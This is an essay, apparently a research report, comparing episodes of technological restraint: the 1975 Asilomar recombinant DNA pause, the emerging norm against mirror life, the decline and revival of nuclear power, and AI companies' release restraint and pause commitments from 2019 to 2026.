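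About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. They disagreed sharply, and Watson now wanted to drop the restrictions. On the last evening lawyers explained that universities might be liable if an experiment made someone ill, which left some scientists more willing to accept rules. The next morning nearly everyone backed a statement that let most experiments resume after a seven-month pause, with precautions that depended on the estimated danger. Scientists would do the riskier work in more secure laboratories, using weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside. They would still put off a few experiments, such as those with DNA from very dangerous microbes.

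In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that turned this approach into detailed rules, with four levels of laboratory containment and a list of forbidden experiments. Scientists who broke the rules could lose their grants, but companies that took no public money did not have to follow them. Early in 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was trying to copy the rat insulin gene before several rivals did, and used carrier DNA that the NIH had not finished approving. The researchers destroyed the material, and the public learned of the lapse only months later.

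Politicians also intervened. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) until early 1977. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research, but scientists lobbied hard against them and none passed. The NIH relaxed its guidelines considerably at the end of 1978 and several more times after that. By the early 1980s most experiments required little more than ordinary laboratory precautions.

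Scientists justified the loosening mainly with new evidence. In 1977 experts on infectious disease concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not realistically cause an epidemic. NIH researchers then put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice, which rarely became infected. Meanwhile laboratories did more and more experiments, and nobody could identify anyone the altered bacteria had harmed.

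Money and foreign competition also favored looser rules. Boyer had co-founded Genentech in 1976 to make drugs such as human insulin in bacteria. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert was also trying to make insulin in bacteria, but American rules required the highest level of containment for its method, so the team went to a military laboratory at Porton Down in England. Genentech used chemically made DNA, which the rules restricted much less, and announced its success that September. American scientists warned that strict rules would drive research abroad, and Britain was relaxing its own rules at the time. The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that such pressures explained the loosening better than the evidence did. Both probably mattered. The NIH could hardly have relaxed the rules so far if the results had been alarming, but it might well have moved more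 slowly if there had been no industry to lose to other countries.

The field was also small enough that a few dozen people who knew one another could start a pause quickly and end it just as quickly. Herzog and Parson, who compared twelve past moratoria, distinguish those that manage a risk from those that reflect a conflict of principle or serve as a bargaining tool. The 1974 pause was meant to manage a risk, so most scientists saw no reason to continue it once they believed they could manage that risk without it. A safer technique would not change the mind of someone who thinks cloning people is wrong in principle.

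In February 2025 scientists returned to Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary, and critics questioned whether the original meeting deserved its reputation as a model. Most of the people invited in 1975 wanted to do the research, and almost no one represented the public. The organisers also limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic modification of people. Hurlbut, the Arizona State scholar who commented on embryo editing, had argued for years that people learned from Asilomar to let scientists decide which dangers matter and to expect the law to follow.

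Leaving weapons off the agenda looks especially bad now, because Soviet scientists attended the meeting at about the time their government was setting up a secret programme to make weapons with genetic engineering. But the meeting probably reached agreement in four days only because its agenda was so narrow. Berg doubted that scientists could do the same in a field with more money at stake, and warned in *Nature* in 2008 that it is too late for this approach once company scientists dominate a line of research.

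### Mirror life, 2024 to 2026

No company is yet trying to build mirror life, and nobody has the means to. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand, but all known life builds its DNA and proteins from only one form. A mirror organism would use the opposite form throughout. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to make one in ten to thirty years. Immune systems and natural predators might not recognise mirror bacteria, which could then spread through the environment and kill people, animals and plants.

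In *Opening remarks* to a workshop at the US National Academies, Smith (2025) pointed out that a 1992 letter in *Science* had raised this danger. For a long time few people took it up. According to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, a 2026 article by Stephen Ornes, about thirty synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia in February 2019 to suggest exciting, risky projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund, and mirror bacteria became one of their leading candidates. That year the foundation awarded three million dollars for work on mirror cells, and the funder Open Philanthropy began to support biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT. Ornes recounts that Esvelt started reading up on whether mirror life was worth worrying about.

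In December 2024, Esvelt and 37 other scientists published a warning in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). Most said they had initially doubted that mirror bacteria could pose major risks. The group now thought that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They wanted research with that goal to be prohibited, and funders to declare publicly that they would not pay for it. The group included recipients of the 2019 grant, as Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reported. Two members, Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, had hoped to help create mirror life.

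The scientists who signed gave up an ambition, but forgoing mirror life deprived other people of little. Mirror-image molecules may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. But chemists can already make many of them without mirror bacteria, and Adamala and colleagues asked for no new restrictions on that work. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) found few foreseeable benefits in mirror life beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror life with nuclear weapons, which gave the countries that had them a strategic advantage.

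#### How the norm has spread

After a meeting on mirror life at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating it unless research showed convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. Two of the 38 authors described the meeting and statement in Think Global Health, and said that all research they knew of aimed at making mirror bacteria had stopped. Further meetings followed in Paris, Manchester and elsewhere.

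The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board soon joined in, warning in a brief that mirror life could threaten humanity in some scenarios. In 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association jointly called for national and international safeguards and repeated their view that nobody should ever create mirror organisms. The British government has promised to work on the risks, including through international discussions, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026).

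These endorsements are less independent than they look. A new non-profit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, asked the US National Academies to hold their workshop, according to the published proceedings. It also supported a workshop on governance and public engagement, which Gillum and Daemmrich discuss in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'*. The fund provides the secretariat for an international group drafting policy recommendations, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*. Two of that group's four chairs, Wilmot James and Chenli Liu, signed the *Science* warning.

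None of this makes the warning wrong. Finnemore and Sikkink would expect a small group of norm entrepreneurs with an organisation behind them, and Liu's position as head of a major Chinese research institute helps, since other norms have had trouble winning over the countries that matter most. But the number of institutions repeating the warning is better evidence of how well the campaign has done than of how dangerous mirror bacteria would be.

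#### The sceptics

Some scientists think the danger of mirror life is exaggerated. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, said in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would compete badly with ordinary ones and not survive well. He also doubted it was wise to raise an alarm so far in advance. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, says in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that some mirror-image molecules have provoked strong immune responses in animals, and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror bacteria. He expects drug-resistant germs to be the greater threat.

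Perrin's evidence concerns fragments, and an immune system might respond to a fragment but still fail to clear a living bacterium. But the warning also rests on inference, and its authors admit that their analysis is uncertain. Some of this uncertainty could be resolved without building anything dangerous. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is offering grants for research on how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would work. As in 1974, the restraint will probably weaken if the results are reassuring, and in this case it should.

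According to the Pandora Report (2026), panellists at a June 2026 meeting said that nobody was actively working to create mirror organisms, although some researchers were working on components. The dispute is therefore not yet between people who are building mirror organisms and people who have chosen not to.

#### Where to draw the line

The main disagreement is over those components. A cell needs ribosomes to make its proteins, and some scientists would ban making mirror-image ones. Others want to use mirror ribosomes to manufacture useful molecules. In a September 2025 commentary for *Nature*, listed in *Mirror Life* (2025), the biochemist Ting Zhu discussed whether to stop research on mirror-image biology. Zhu makes mirror molecules in China and did not sign the *Science* warning.

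Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, suggests starting with a global moratorium on research explicitly meant to bring mirror cells closer. He told BBC Science Focus that he would rather nobody made mirror ribosomes, but could accept them if nobody ever put one into a living organism or synthetic cell. His moratorium would be easy to agree on because no known research would have to stop. It would also not cover the most likely route to mirror life, in which chemists and cell builders each make progress for their own good reasons until someone can combine the results.

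Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38 authors, wants to set the limit well before anyone makes a complete mirror bacterium. He argues that if the only limit is just short of disaster, crossing it even slightly puts the world at risk. He also says that current research is already eroding some of the possible limits. Oehm co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, so he has a reason to prefer rules that permit such work, but most of the people calling for restraint would permit it too. Heritable genome editing has a similar problem, because its norm forbids starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo but permits most of the research that would make such a pregnancy safer to attempt.

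#### Rivals and companies

Mirror bacteria would be a poor weapon because they would also threaten whoever released them, so a country has less reason to build them just because a rival might. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, published by the research organisation RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) say the United States should commit clearly to not developing mirror life even if it suspects others of doing so. The physicists of 1939 and 1940 concluded the opposite about the bomb, since a country could hope to deter a nuclear attack with bombs of its own. Adamala and colleagues also recommend that any research on defences be open and international, which would make it harder to mistake for a weapons programme.

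A norm is unlikely to restrain terrorists who want to do as much harm as possible, because they don't care about the respect of other scientists. The two writers in Think Global Health therefore want governments to make rules while the work still requires rare skills and a lot of money. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who signed the warning, is less sure how much time remains. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, he thinks a sufficiently mischievous person could already make a start from the published research. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports a possible way to detect mirror life, but detection might come too late if the bacteria had already spread.

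A more ordinary worry is that a company will want to build mirror life. John Glass, another of the 38, told Noema he could imagine a future drug company promising to make a completely safe version and keep it contained. Such a company would have investors and perhaps patients on its side, and mirror life has no such backers yet. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) reports that Adam Day of the United Nations University told a panel that regulators often give technologies serious attention only after markets have come to depend on them. Biologists have at least started much earlier this time. Proposals for binding rules include a ban through the Biological Weapons Convention and legal limits on the mirror DNA that companies may sell, but none has been adopted.

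The norm against making mirror bacteria has not yet been really tested, because nobody could have made one in the two years since the warning. Berg and his colleagues, by contrast, put off experiments they could have done that summer. The first serious test may come when someone can build a working mirror ribosome and has a profitable use for it.

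## Nuclear power since the 1970s: restraint on a valuable technology

Unlike mirror life, nuclear power already works. It also has far more commercial value than cloning or embryo editing promised, because cheap electricity is valuable to any economy. Even so, many countries that could have built more reactors stopped building them, and some closed reactors that still ran well. No treaty required this, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which restricts nuclear weapons, explicitly protects the right to civilian nuclear power.

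Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives this as an example of a widespread practice that seems to put countries at a competitive disadvantage. Hanson's puzzle on Overcoming Bias also began with nuclear power, since one country's regulation should have made its rivals keener to build reactors. If disapproval among the world's elites held reactors back, then a norm can restrain a technology that countries badly want. But reactors are expensive, and a country without one may have found a cheaper source of power.

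### The slowdown in numbers

Construction began on close to 300 reactors in the 1970s, well over 100 in the 1980s and only about 30 in the 1990s. Starts then recovered to about 50 in the 2000s and 60 in the 2010s, with China responsible for nearly half. There were eleven starts in 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026), and only 2009 and 2010 had more in the past forty years.

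Reactors supplied around 18% of the world's electricity in the late 1990s, according to *The Path to a New Era for Nuclear Energy* (2025), from the International Energy Agency (IEA). They now supply 9%, even though they produced more electricity in 2025 than in any earlier year. Nuclear power stagnated while the world's use of electricity kept growing.

Construction costs diverged widely between countries. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compiles overnight costs, which leave out interest, for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, summarises the results in 2010 dollars. American reactors cost roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in the 1960s, and up to nearly $11,000 if they opened after 1979. In South Korea the cost fell from about $3,500 for the first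 reactor, begun in 1972, to $1,690 for two begun in 1997, and then rose slightly. French costs rose modestly while the state utility repeated one design, then jumped when it moved to more complex ones.

In a published reply to this study, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) objected that interest is a large part of a reactor's real cost, that the French figures left out €10 billion of engineering and other expenses, and that the Korean figures came from the country's own nuclear utility and had not been audited. They also pointed out that costs rose from the 1970s onwards in almost every country in the data other than South Korea. These are good reasons to doubt that reactors get cheaper with practice. They are weaker reasons to doubt the cost gap between countries, because adding interest would make the slow American projects look even more expensive.

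Recent plants differ in the same way. The IEA gives these costs per kilowatt in 2023 dollars, again without interest:

| Plant | First estimate | Final cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3 and 4, United States | $5,600 | $14,700 | about 7 years |
| Flamanville 3, France | $3,200 | $11,000 | 12 years |
| Saeul 1 and 2, South Korea | about $2,100 | $2,700 | 2 and 5 years |

The figure for Vogtle's delay comes from the MIT Climate Portal. France did badly this time partly because it was building a new design after a long break and had to rebuild its suppliers and skills.

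### Why construction slowed

The slowdown began before any of the famous accidents. Csereklyei (2013) points out in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* that construction starts fell significantly from 1977, before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. According to Koomey and colleagues, American utilities had already made 40% of their eventual reactor cancellations by the time of the accident.

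One reason was that people used much less electricity than planners had expected. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted that the country would need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016. About 500 would have supplied all the electricity Americans actually used, according to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*.

High interest rates in the 1970s should also have discouraged reactor construction, because owners spend most of the money years before they sell any electricity. But when Csereklyei compared 31 countries from 1965 to 2009, energy use predicted how much reactor capacity they were building, and interest rates did not. Many of those countries had state utilities that could borrow cheaply, so rates probably mattered more to private American companies.

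Cheap gas came too late to explain the first collapse. From 1978 to 1987, a federal law discouraged American utilities from burning gas in new power stations. Cheap gas has mattered more since then, because a gas plant takes only about two years to build.

Regulation tightened quickly in the United States. Pielke reports that the number of federal guides to acceptable design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 by 1978, and that regulators often applied new rules to half-built plants, so builders sometimes had to tear out finished work. Reactors under construction at the time of Three Mile Island had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones.

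In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues tried to measure how much of the increase in construction costs came from safety rules. They divided the cost of a standard American plant into 61 accounts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase. Changing rules and poor management both contributed to this, but the accounts do not separate their effects.

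They therefore looked more closely at the containment building, the steel and concrete shell meant to hold in radioactive material during an accident. Between 1976 and 2017, interruptions by inspectors and other safety staff accounted for about 30% of the rise in its cost. Redesign, partly for safety, accounted for roughly another 30%. Most of the rest came from workers getting slower for reasons not directly caused by any rule, such as waiting for tools and materials. The building is only 3 or 4% of a plant's cost, so the proportions may be different for the rest of the plant.

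Disapproval can also raise costs. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in American states with more pro-environmental politics, while coal plants did not. Many leading environmentalists of the time preferred coal to nuclear power. So a utility that abandoned a reactor because of its price may have been responding indirectly to local opinion.

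Fear had its clearest effect after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. Csereklyei found that Chernobyl reduced reactor construction worldwide but Three Mile Island did not. She also discusses an earlier study by Matthew Fuhrmann that found an effect for both accidents. In some regions, the effect of Chernobyl wore off after ten to thirty years.

In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (2024), Makarin, Qian and Wang argue that the fossil fuel industry exploited this fear. After Chernobyl, but not before, members of Congress who received more donations from the industry voted against nuclear power more often. British members of parliament sponsored by mining unions also became much more likely to speak against it. The slowdown was concentrated in democracies, where lobbyists and frightened voters have the most influence.

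According to Reason's *Nuclear Power Saves Lives* (2025), this study implies that the world built nearly 400 fewer plants because of Chernobyl. That estimate is probably too high. Reactors often took a decade to build, so the fall in construction starts after 1977 would have reduced the number of new plants in the late 1980s anyway.

### Germany's three-month moratorium

Germany had little to learn about its own reactors from the accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, since no tsunami of that kind threatens them. Only months earlier, Angela Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lifetimes, weakening a phase-out that an earlier government had agreed in 2000. Three days after the tsunami, Merkel suspended the extension for three months. The authorities shut the seven oldest reactors during that time, and an eighth was already out of service.

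None of the eight reactors restarted. At the end of June, parliament voted 513 to 79 to close the remaining nine by the end of 2022. Matthew Barnett cites the case in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* as a warning that a temporary halt can become permanent.

Politics did more than the law to keep the reactors shut during those three months, and courts later ruled that the closure of one plant, Biblis, had been unlawful. In late March the Greens won control of Baden-Württemberg, a state that conservatives had governed for almost six decades. The government's reactor safety commission found German plants fairly robust, but a separate ethics commission, whose members included a bishop and a sociologist, recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade. By the summer nearly every party agreed, so hardly anyone with influence still argued for restarting the reactors.

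After the decision, Germany burned more fossil fuel to replace the lost nuclear electricity. A study cited by Makarin and colleagues estimates the social cost, mainly from air pollution, at three to eight billion euros a year.

Several neighbours made similar decisions. In May 2011 the Swiss government decided not to replace its reactors when they closed. In June about 94% of Italian voters rejected a plan to return to nuclear power, which Italy had abandoned after Chernobyl. That autumn Belgium's parties confirmed that they would carry out a phase-out dating from 2003, three years after Germany's first one.

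This looks like imitation, but the evidence is weaker than for the vaccine suspensions of 2021. The Italians had begun organising their referendum before the Fukushima accident, and the Swiss had argued about reactors for decades. Britain, Poland and the Czech Republic kept their nuclear plans after the accident.

Some countries declared a halt and did not keep to it. After Three Mile Island, Sweden held a referendum and decided to phase out nuclear power by 2010, but it let utilities finish the plants they were building and still relies on reactors today. After Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident in history, Ukraine's parliament declared a five-year moratorium on new reactors in 1990, as The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown* recounts. It lifted the moratorium after three years, during an energy shortage. In 2023, Ukraine was getting about half its electricity from reactors.

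### The World Bank's unwritten rule

The World Bank, which lends to developing countries, has financed the construction of only one nuclear plant, in Italy in 1959. The bank had no formal ban on nuclear lending until 2013, according to the American Nuclear Society's *World Bank to fund SMRs and nuclear life extensions* (2025). For more than fifty years it refused such loans under what the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Nuclear Energy at the World Bank* calls a "long-standing, informal policy".

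This is about as close as an institution can get to an informal elite norm. According to the Centre for Financial Accountability, the bank wrote the rule down only after Fukushima, once its funders had raised concerns about accidents. The bank also had ordinary reasons for caution, because a reactor is an enormous investment and many poor countries had neither a large enough grid nor an experienced regulator.

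The refusal did not stop countries that were determined to build. Egypt and Bangladesh turned to Russia, which is supplying their reactors and lending them most of the money. The norm among Western-led lenders therefore left a valuable export market to Russia, which did not share that norm.

### The countries that kept building

France got 65% of its electricity from reactors in 2023, more than any other country. It had little oil or gas of its own, and its single state utility kept building reactors after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. South Korea had similar reasons to build reactors and a similarly structured power industry. But a 2015 French law set a target of cutting the nuclear share to 50% by 2025, and in 2017 South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, announced a gradual phase-out. South Korea reversed its policy in 2022, and France dropped its target in 2023.

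China stopped approving new reactors after Fukushima but resumed in 2012. It now has 64 reactors and is building another 37, according to bne IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion* (2026). Russia became the main exporter of reactors. Of the 52 reactors whose construction began between 2017 and 2024, 25 were Chinese designs and 23 were Russian.

Over the past twenty years, China gained about 50 reactors while the rest of the world lost about 50, according to The Ecologist's *Nuclear industry 'is fizzling out'*. The defectors kept the world total roughly steady, but they did not make up for the reactors that other countries never started. They also took over the industry from the Western companies that led it in the 1970s. A country that wants a reactor today will most likely buy a Chinese or Russian one.

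### How much of the slowdown was a norm?

China, whose government has few doubts about reactors, is a useful check on how much nuclear power the rest of the world might have built without an aversion to it. Its newest reactors are among the cheapest anywhere, and it finishes them in about seven years on average. Yet it has mostly chosen other sources, and nuclear power supplies only 5% of its electricity. The Ecologist, which opposes nuclear power, points out that China added 2.5 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2025 and about 275 gigawatts of solar in the first eleven months of that year. A gigawatt of solar panels produces far less electricity over a year than a gigawatt of reactors, but the added solar capacity still produces far more in total.

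No study has directly measured how much the norm against nuclear power contributed to its decline. The norm cannot explain why reactor orders were already collapsing before 1979, when utilities had planned too much capacity and costs were rising. Some safety regulation fixed real faults, so not all of it counts as part of the norm. The norm explains more of what happened later, especially in Western Europe after Chernobyl, and most of the decisions to close reactors early.

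Over the whole period, a shared aversion to nuclear power caused perhaps a quarter to a third of the slowdown, partly by raising costs. This is a guess and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. But even the low end would mean that dozens of large power stations were never built, which is far more than any country gave up by banning cloning.

The aversion to nuclear power was also never universal. It was strong in Germany and Austria but weak in France, so it was closer to a regional norm than to the worldwide consensus against cloned babies. It held best where governments could fall back on coal, gas or a neighbour's electricity.

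### The revival, 2022 to 2026

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and cut gas supplies to Europe, refusing nuclear power became much more expensive. Germany kept its last three reactors running until April 2023, three and a half months past their deadline. Belgium decided to keep two of its reactors for another ten years, and repealed its phase-out law in 2025. Three other Belgian reactors still closed that year.

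Climate policy also increased support for nuclear power. At the UN climate conference in December 2023, more than twenty countries pledged to work towards tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050, and 38 have now signed up, according to World Nuclear News' *Fresh record set for nuclear generation in 2025*. Japan, which had shut all its reactors after Fukushima, was getting 10% of its electricity from nuclear power by 2023. But 19 Japanese reactors are still in long-term outage, according to GRS, a German reactor safety organisation.

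The World Bank's board dropped its ban on financing nuclear energy on 10 June 2025. AFP's *World Bank lifts ban on nuclear energy financing* (2025) reported that the bank's president, Ajay Banga, told staff it would return to nuclear energy "for the first time in decades". He said developing countries' demand for electricity would more than double by 2035. The Center on Global Energy Policy expects investment to grow only gradually.

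Technology companies also want steady power for their data centres. Floodlight's *Nuclear power could solve US electricity needs. But at what cost?* reports that Microsoft agreed to buy all the electricity from a reactor at Three Mile Island for twenty years so that its owner could restart it. The reactor stands next to the one that melted down in 1979. By early 2025, investors were planning up to 25 gigawatts of small modular reactors, mostly for data centres. Builders would make much of each reactor in a factory, which should reduce the delays seen at projects like Vogtle.

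Hanson's account predicts that elites who change their minds will do so together, and on nuclear power they more or less did. The norm of restraint weakened because higher gas prices and growing worry about climate change had increased the drawbacks of keeping it. The danger from reactors was much the same as before, and elites had not learned that it was smaller than they had thought.

So far governments have changed their policies much faster than anyone has built reactors. All the reactors on which construction began in 2025 were in China or Russia. The world added three gigawatts of nuclear capacity that year and retired three, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). The World Nuclear Association calculates that to triple capacity by 2050, builders would have to start about six times as many reactors a year by the mid-2030s as they do now. Western countries no longer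 have many of the suppliers and engineers they would need, because they let the industry shrink for thirty years. This shortage will keep delaying construction even if nobody disapproves of nuclear power any more.

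## AI companies' own restraint, 2019 to 2026

Only a few companies build frontier AI, so they could slow it themselves if they all chose to, whereas decisions to build nuclear reactors involved governments, lenders and utilities in dozens of countries. Since 2019 several AI companies have withheld finished models from the public, and some have promised to stop training if the danger grew too great. But they have hardly ever delayed training a stronger model, which slowing frontier AI would require.

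### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it could often continue in a fitting style for a page. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would publish only a much smaller version for now, because people could use the full model to write misleading news articles or spam in bulk.

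OpenAI hoped to start a norm. It noted that biologists and computer security experts had long debated when to publish dangerous findings, and thought AI researchers would eventually have to do the same. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that other researchers could copy GPT-2. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, helped write the announcement.

Over the next nine months OpenAI published larger and larger versions of GPT-2, watching how people used each one before releasing the next. That August it reported that Hugging Face, which distributes AI models, and the Allen Institute for AI had adopted the same staged release. The startup AI21 Labs published only a small version of its own text generator, and pointed out that it was no bigger than models already available. OpenAI had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, yet nobody had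 published a model of the full size.

The restraint applied only to publishing, however. While OpenAI was still deciding what to do with GPT-2, the chip company Nvidia trained a version more than five times as large.

In November 2019 OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2. The company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", and in a survey by researchers at Cornell University, readers found the full version's writing only slightly more credible than the previous version's. Other developers had published larger models since August, so withholding GPT-2 no longer protected anyone. Like the biologists after 1975, the researchers relaxed once the danger looked smaller. OpenAI had given up little revenue by waiting, because hardly anyone was selling language models yet.

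From 2020, OpenAI sold access to its best models over the internet but did not release their weights, the numbers that define a trained model. Withholding the weights allows a company to block misuse, but it also protects a valuable product, so it is poor evidence of what a company would give up for safety.

### Google's chatbots and the release of ChatGPT

Google held back its chatbots for longer. Two of its engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, built one called Meena, later renamed LaMDA, that could argue about philosophy and make puns. According to Business Insider, executives repeatedly stopped them from sharing it with outside researchers or the public, saying it did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness.

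Google also had commercial reasons for caution, some of which staff described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), a report based on interviews with six current and former employees of Google and Meta. A single chatbot answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links, and Google might be liable if the answer did harm. Both companies also worried about bad publicity. In 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in less than a day, after users got it to say that Hitler was right. Meta released a chatbot in August 2022, but its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said it was boring "because it was made safe". That November, Meta took down Galactica, a model for summarising research, after three days of criticism.

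This was convergent restraint, and fear of blame helped sustain it, as in Hanson's account of regulators. It ended when OpenAI, which had less to fear, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. More than a million people used it in the first five days. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, said the technology was not necessarily better than what Google and Meta already had. A Google employee thought people were more willing to forgive OpenAI because it was newer and had "fewer sins to pay for".

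In December 2022, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that the company had to move "conservatively" because of "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. By late January, Google had reportedly declared a "code red" and proposed a "green lane" to shorten its safety reviews. It launched a test version of its own chatbot on 6 February 2023, Fortune (2023) reported, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared.

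OpenAI gained millions of users and billions of dollars from Microsoft after it broke with other companies' caution and released ChatGPT, whereas He Jiankui lost his job and was imprisoned after he broke the norm against editing embryos. Google had meanwhile been losing researchers because of its caution. Some were frustrated that their work never reached the public, and some, including Shazeer, had left to found companies. Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's AI ethics team until the company fired her, thought Google had been slow because it had no business reason strong enough to justify risking its reputation. It had such a reason once ChatGPT threatened its search engine.

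Keeping chatbots private probably slowed the field a little. Google kept improving its models, but ChatGPT's success attracted competitors and the investment that paid for much larger models, and an earlier release might have attracted both sooner. Nobody has measured this effect, and Google's executives did not intend it.

### The 2023 pause letter

The best-known attempt to stop the race was an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about dangerous technologies. The letter was dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for a public and verifiable pause that included every key developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.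 Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and outsiders would audit compliance. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed that other AI research and products already on sale could continue.

A footnote listed human cloning and changes to the human germline among the technologies that society had already paused. The norms against both had lasted, but they had required little sacrifice, whereas the leading AI companies would have had to give up what they competed on.

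More than 1,100 people had signed the open letter by the end of March, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Kahn (2023) noted that two heads of AI companies had signed, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, also signed, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The total eventually passed 31,000, but the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

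No leading laboratory announced a pause. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. But he complained that the letter lacked technical detail, and OpenAI did not promise to wait for anyone. Musk launched a rival AI company a few months after signing, as Gizmodo pointed out. His signature had not committed him to anything, and investors still backed the company after he broke with the letter.

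Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, still believes that a pause in 2023 "made little sense". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks what anyone would have done with the extra time, since the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable argument about laboratory research but a weaker reply to the letter as a whole, because the signatories also wanted new regulators and auditors, which take years to organise however capable the models are.

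Most of the people who signed the 2023 letter calling for an AI pause were asking others to stop, unlike the biologists who called for a pause in 1974, who began by stopping their own experiments.

### Promises to pause, and their withdrawal

In September 2023, six months after the letter, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. The company committed to pausing development if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research institute GovAI. Anthropic's own wording was a little softer. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, the company says the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in such a case.

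OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a similar policy within eight months. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to set a limit on the risks it would tolerate and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below that limit. The commitments let each company choose its own limit and set no penalty for exceeding it.

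GovAI notes that such policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. One company's practice became common in the industry and then partly entered the law, as Finnemore and Sikkink expect successful norms to do. But the California and New York laws require companies only to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, not to pause if their safeguards fall behind.

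Meanwhile, companies were weakening their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had promised to pause regardless of what others did, but withdrew that promise on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic attributed the change in the third main version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to a collective action problem. It argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

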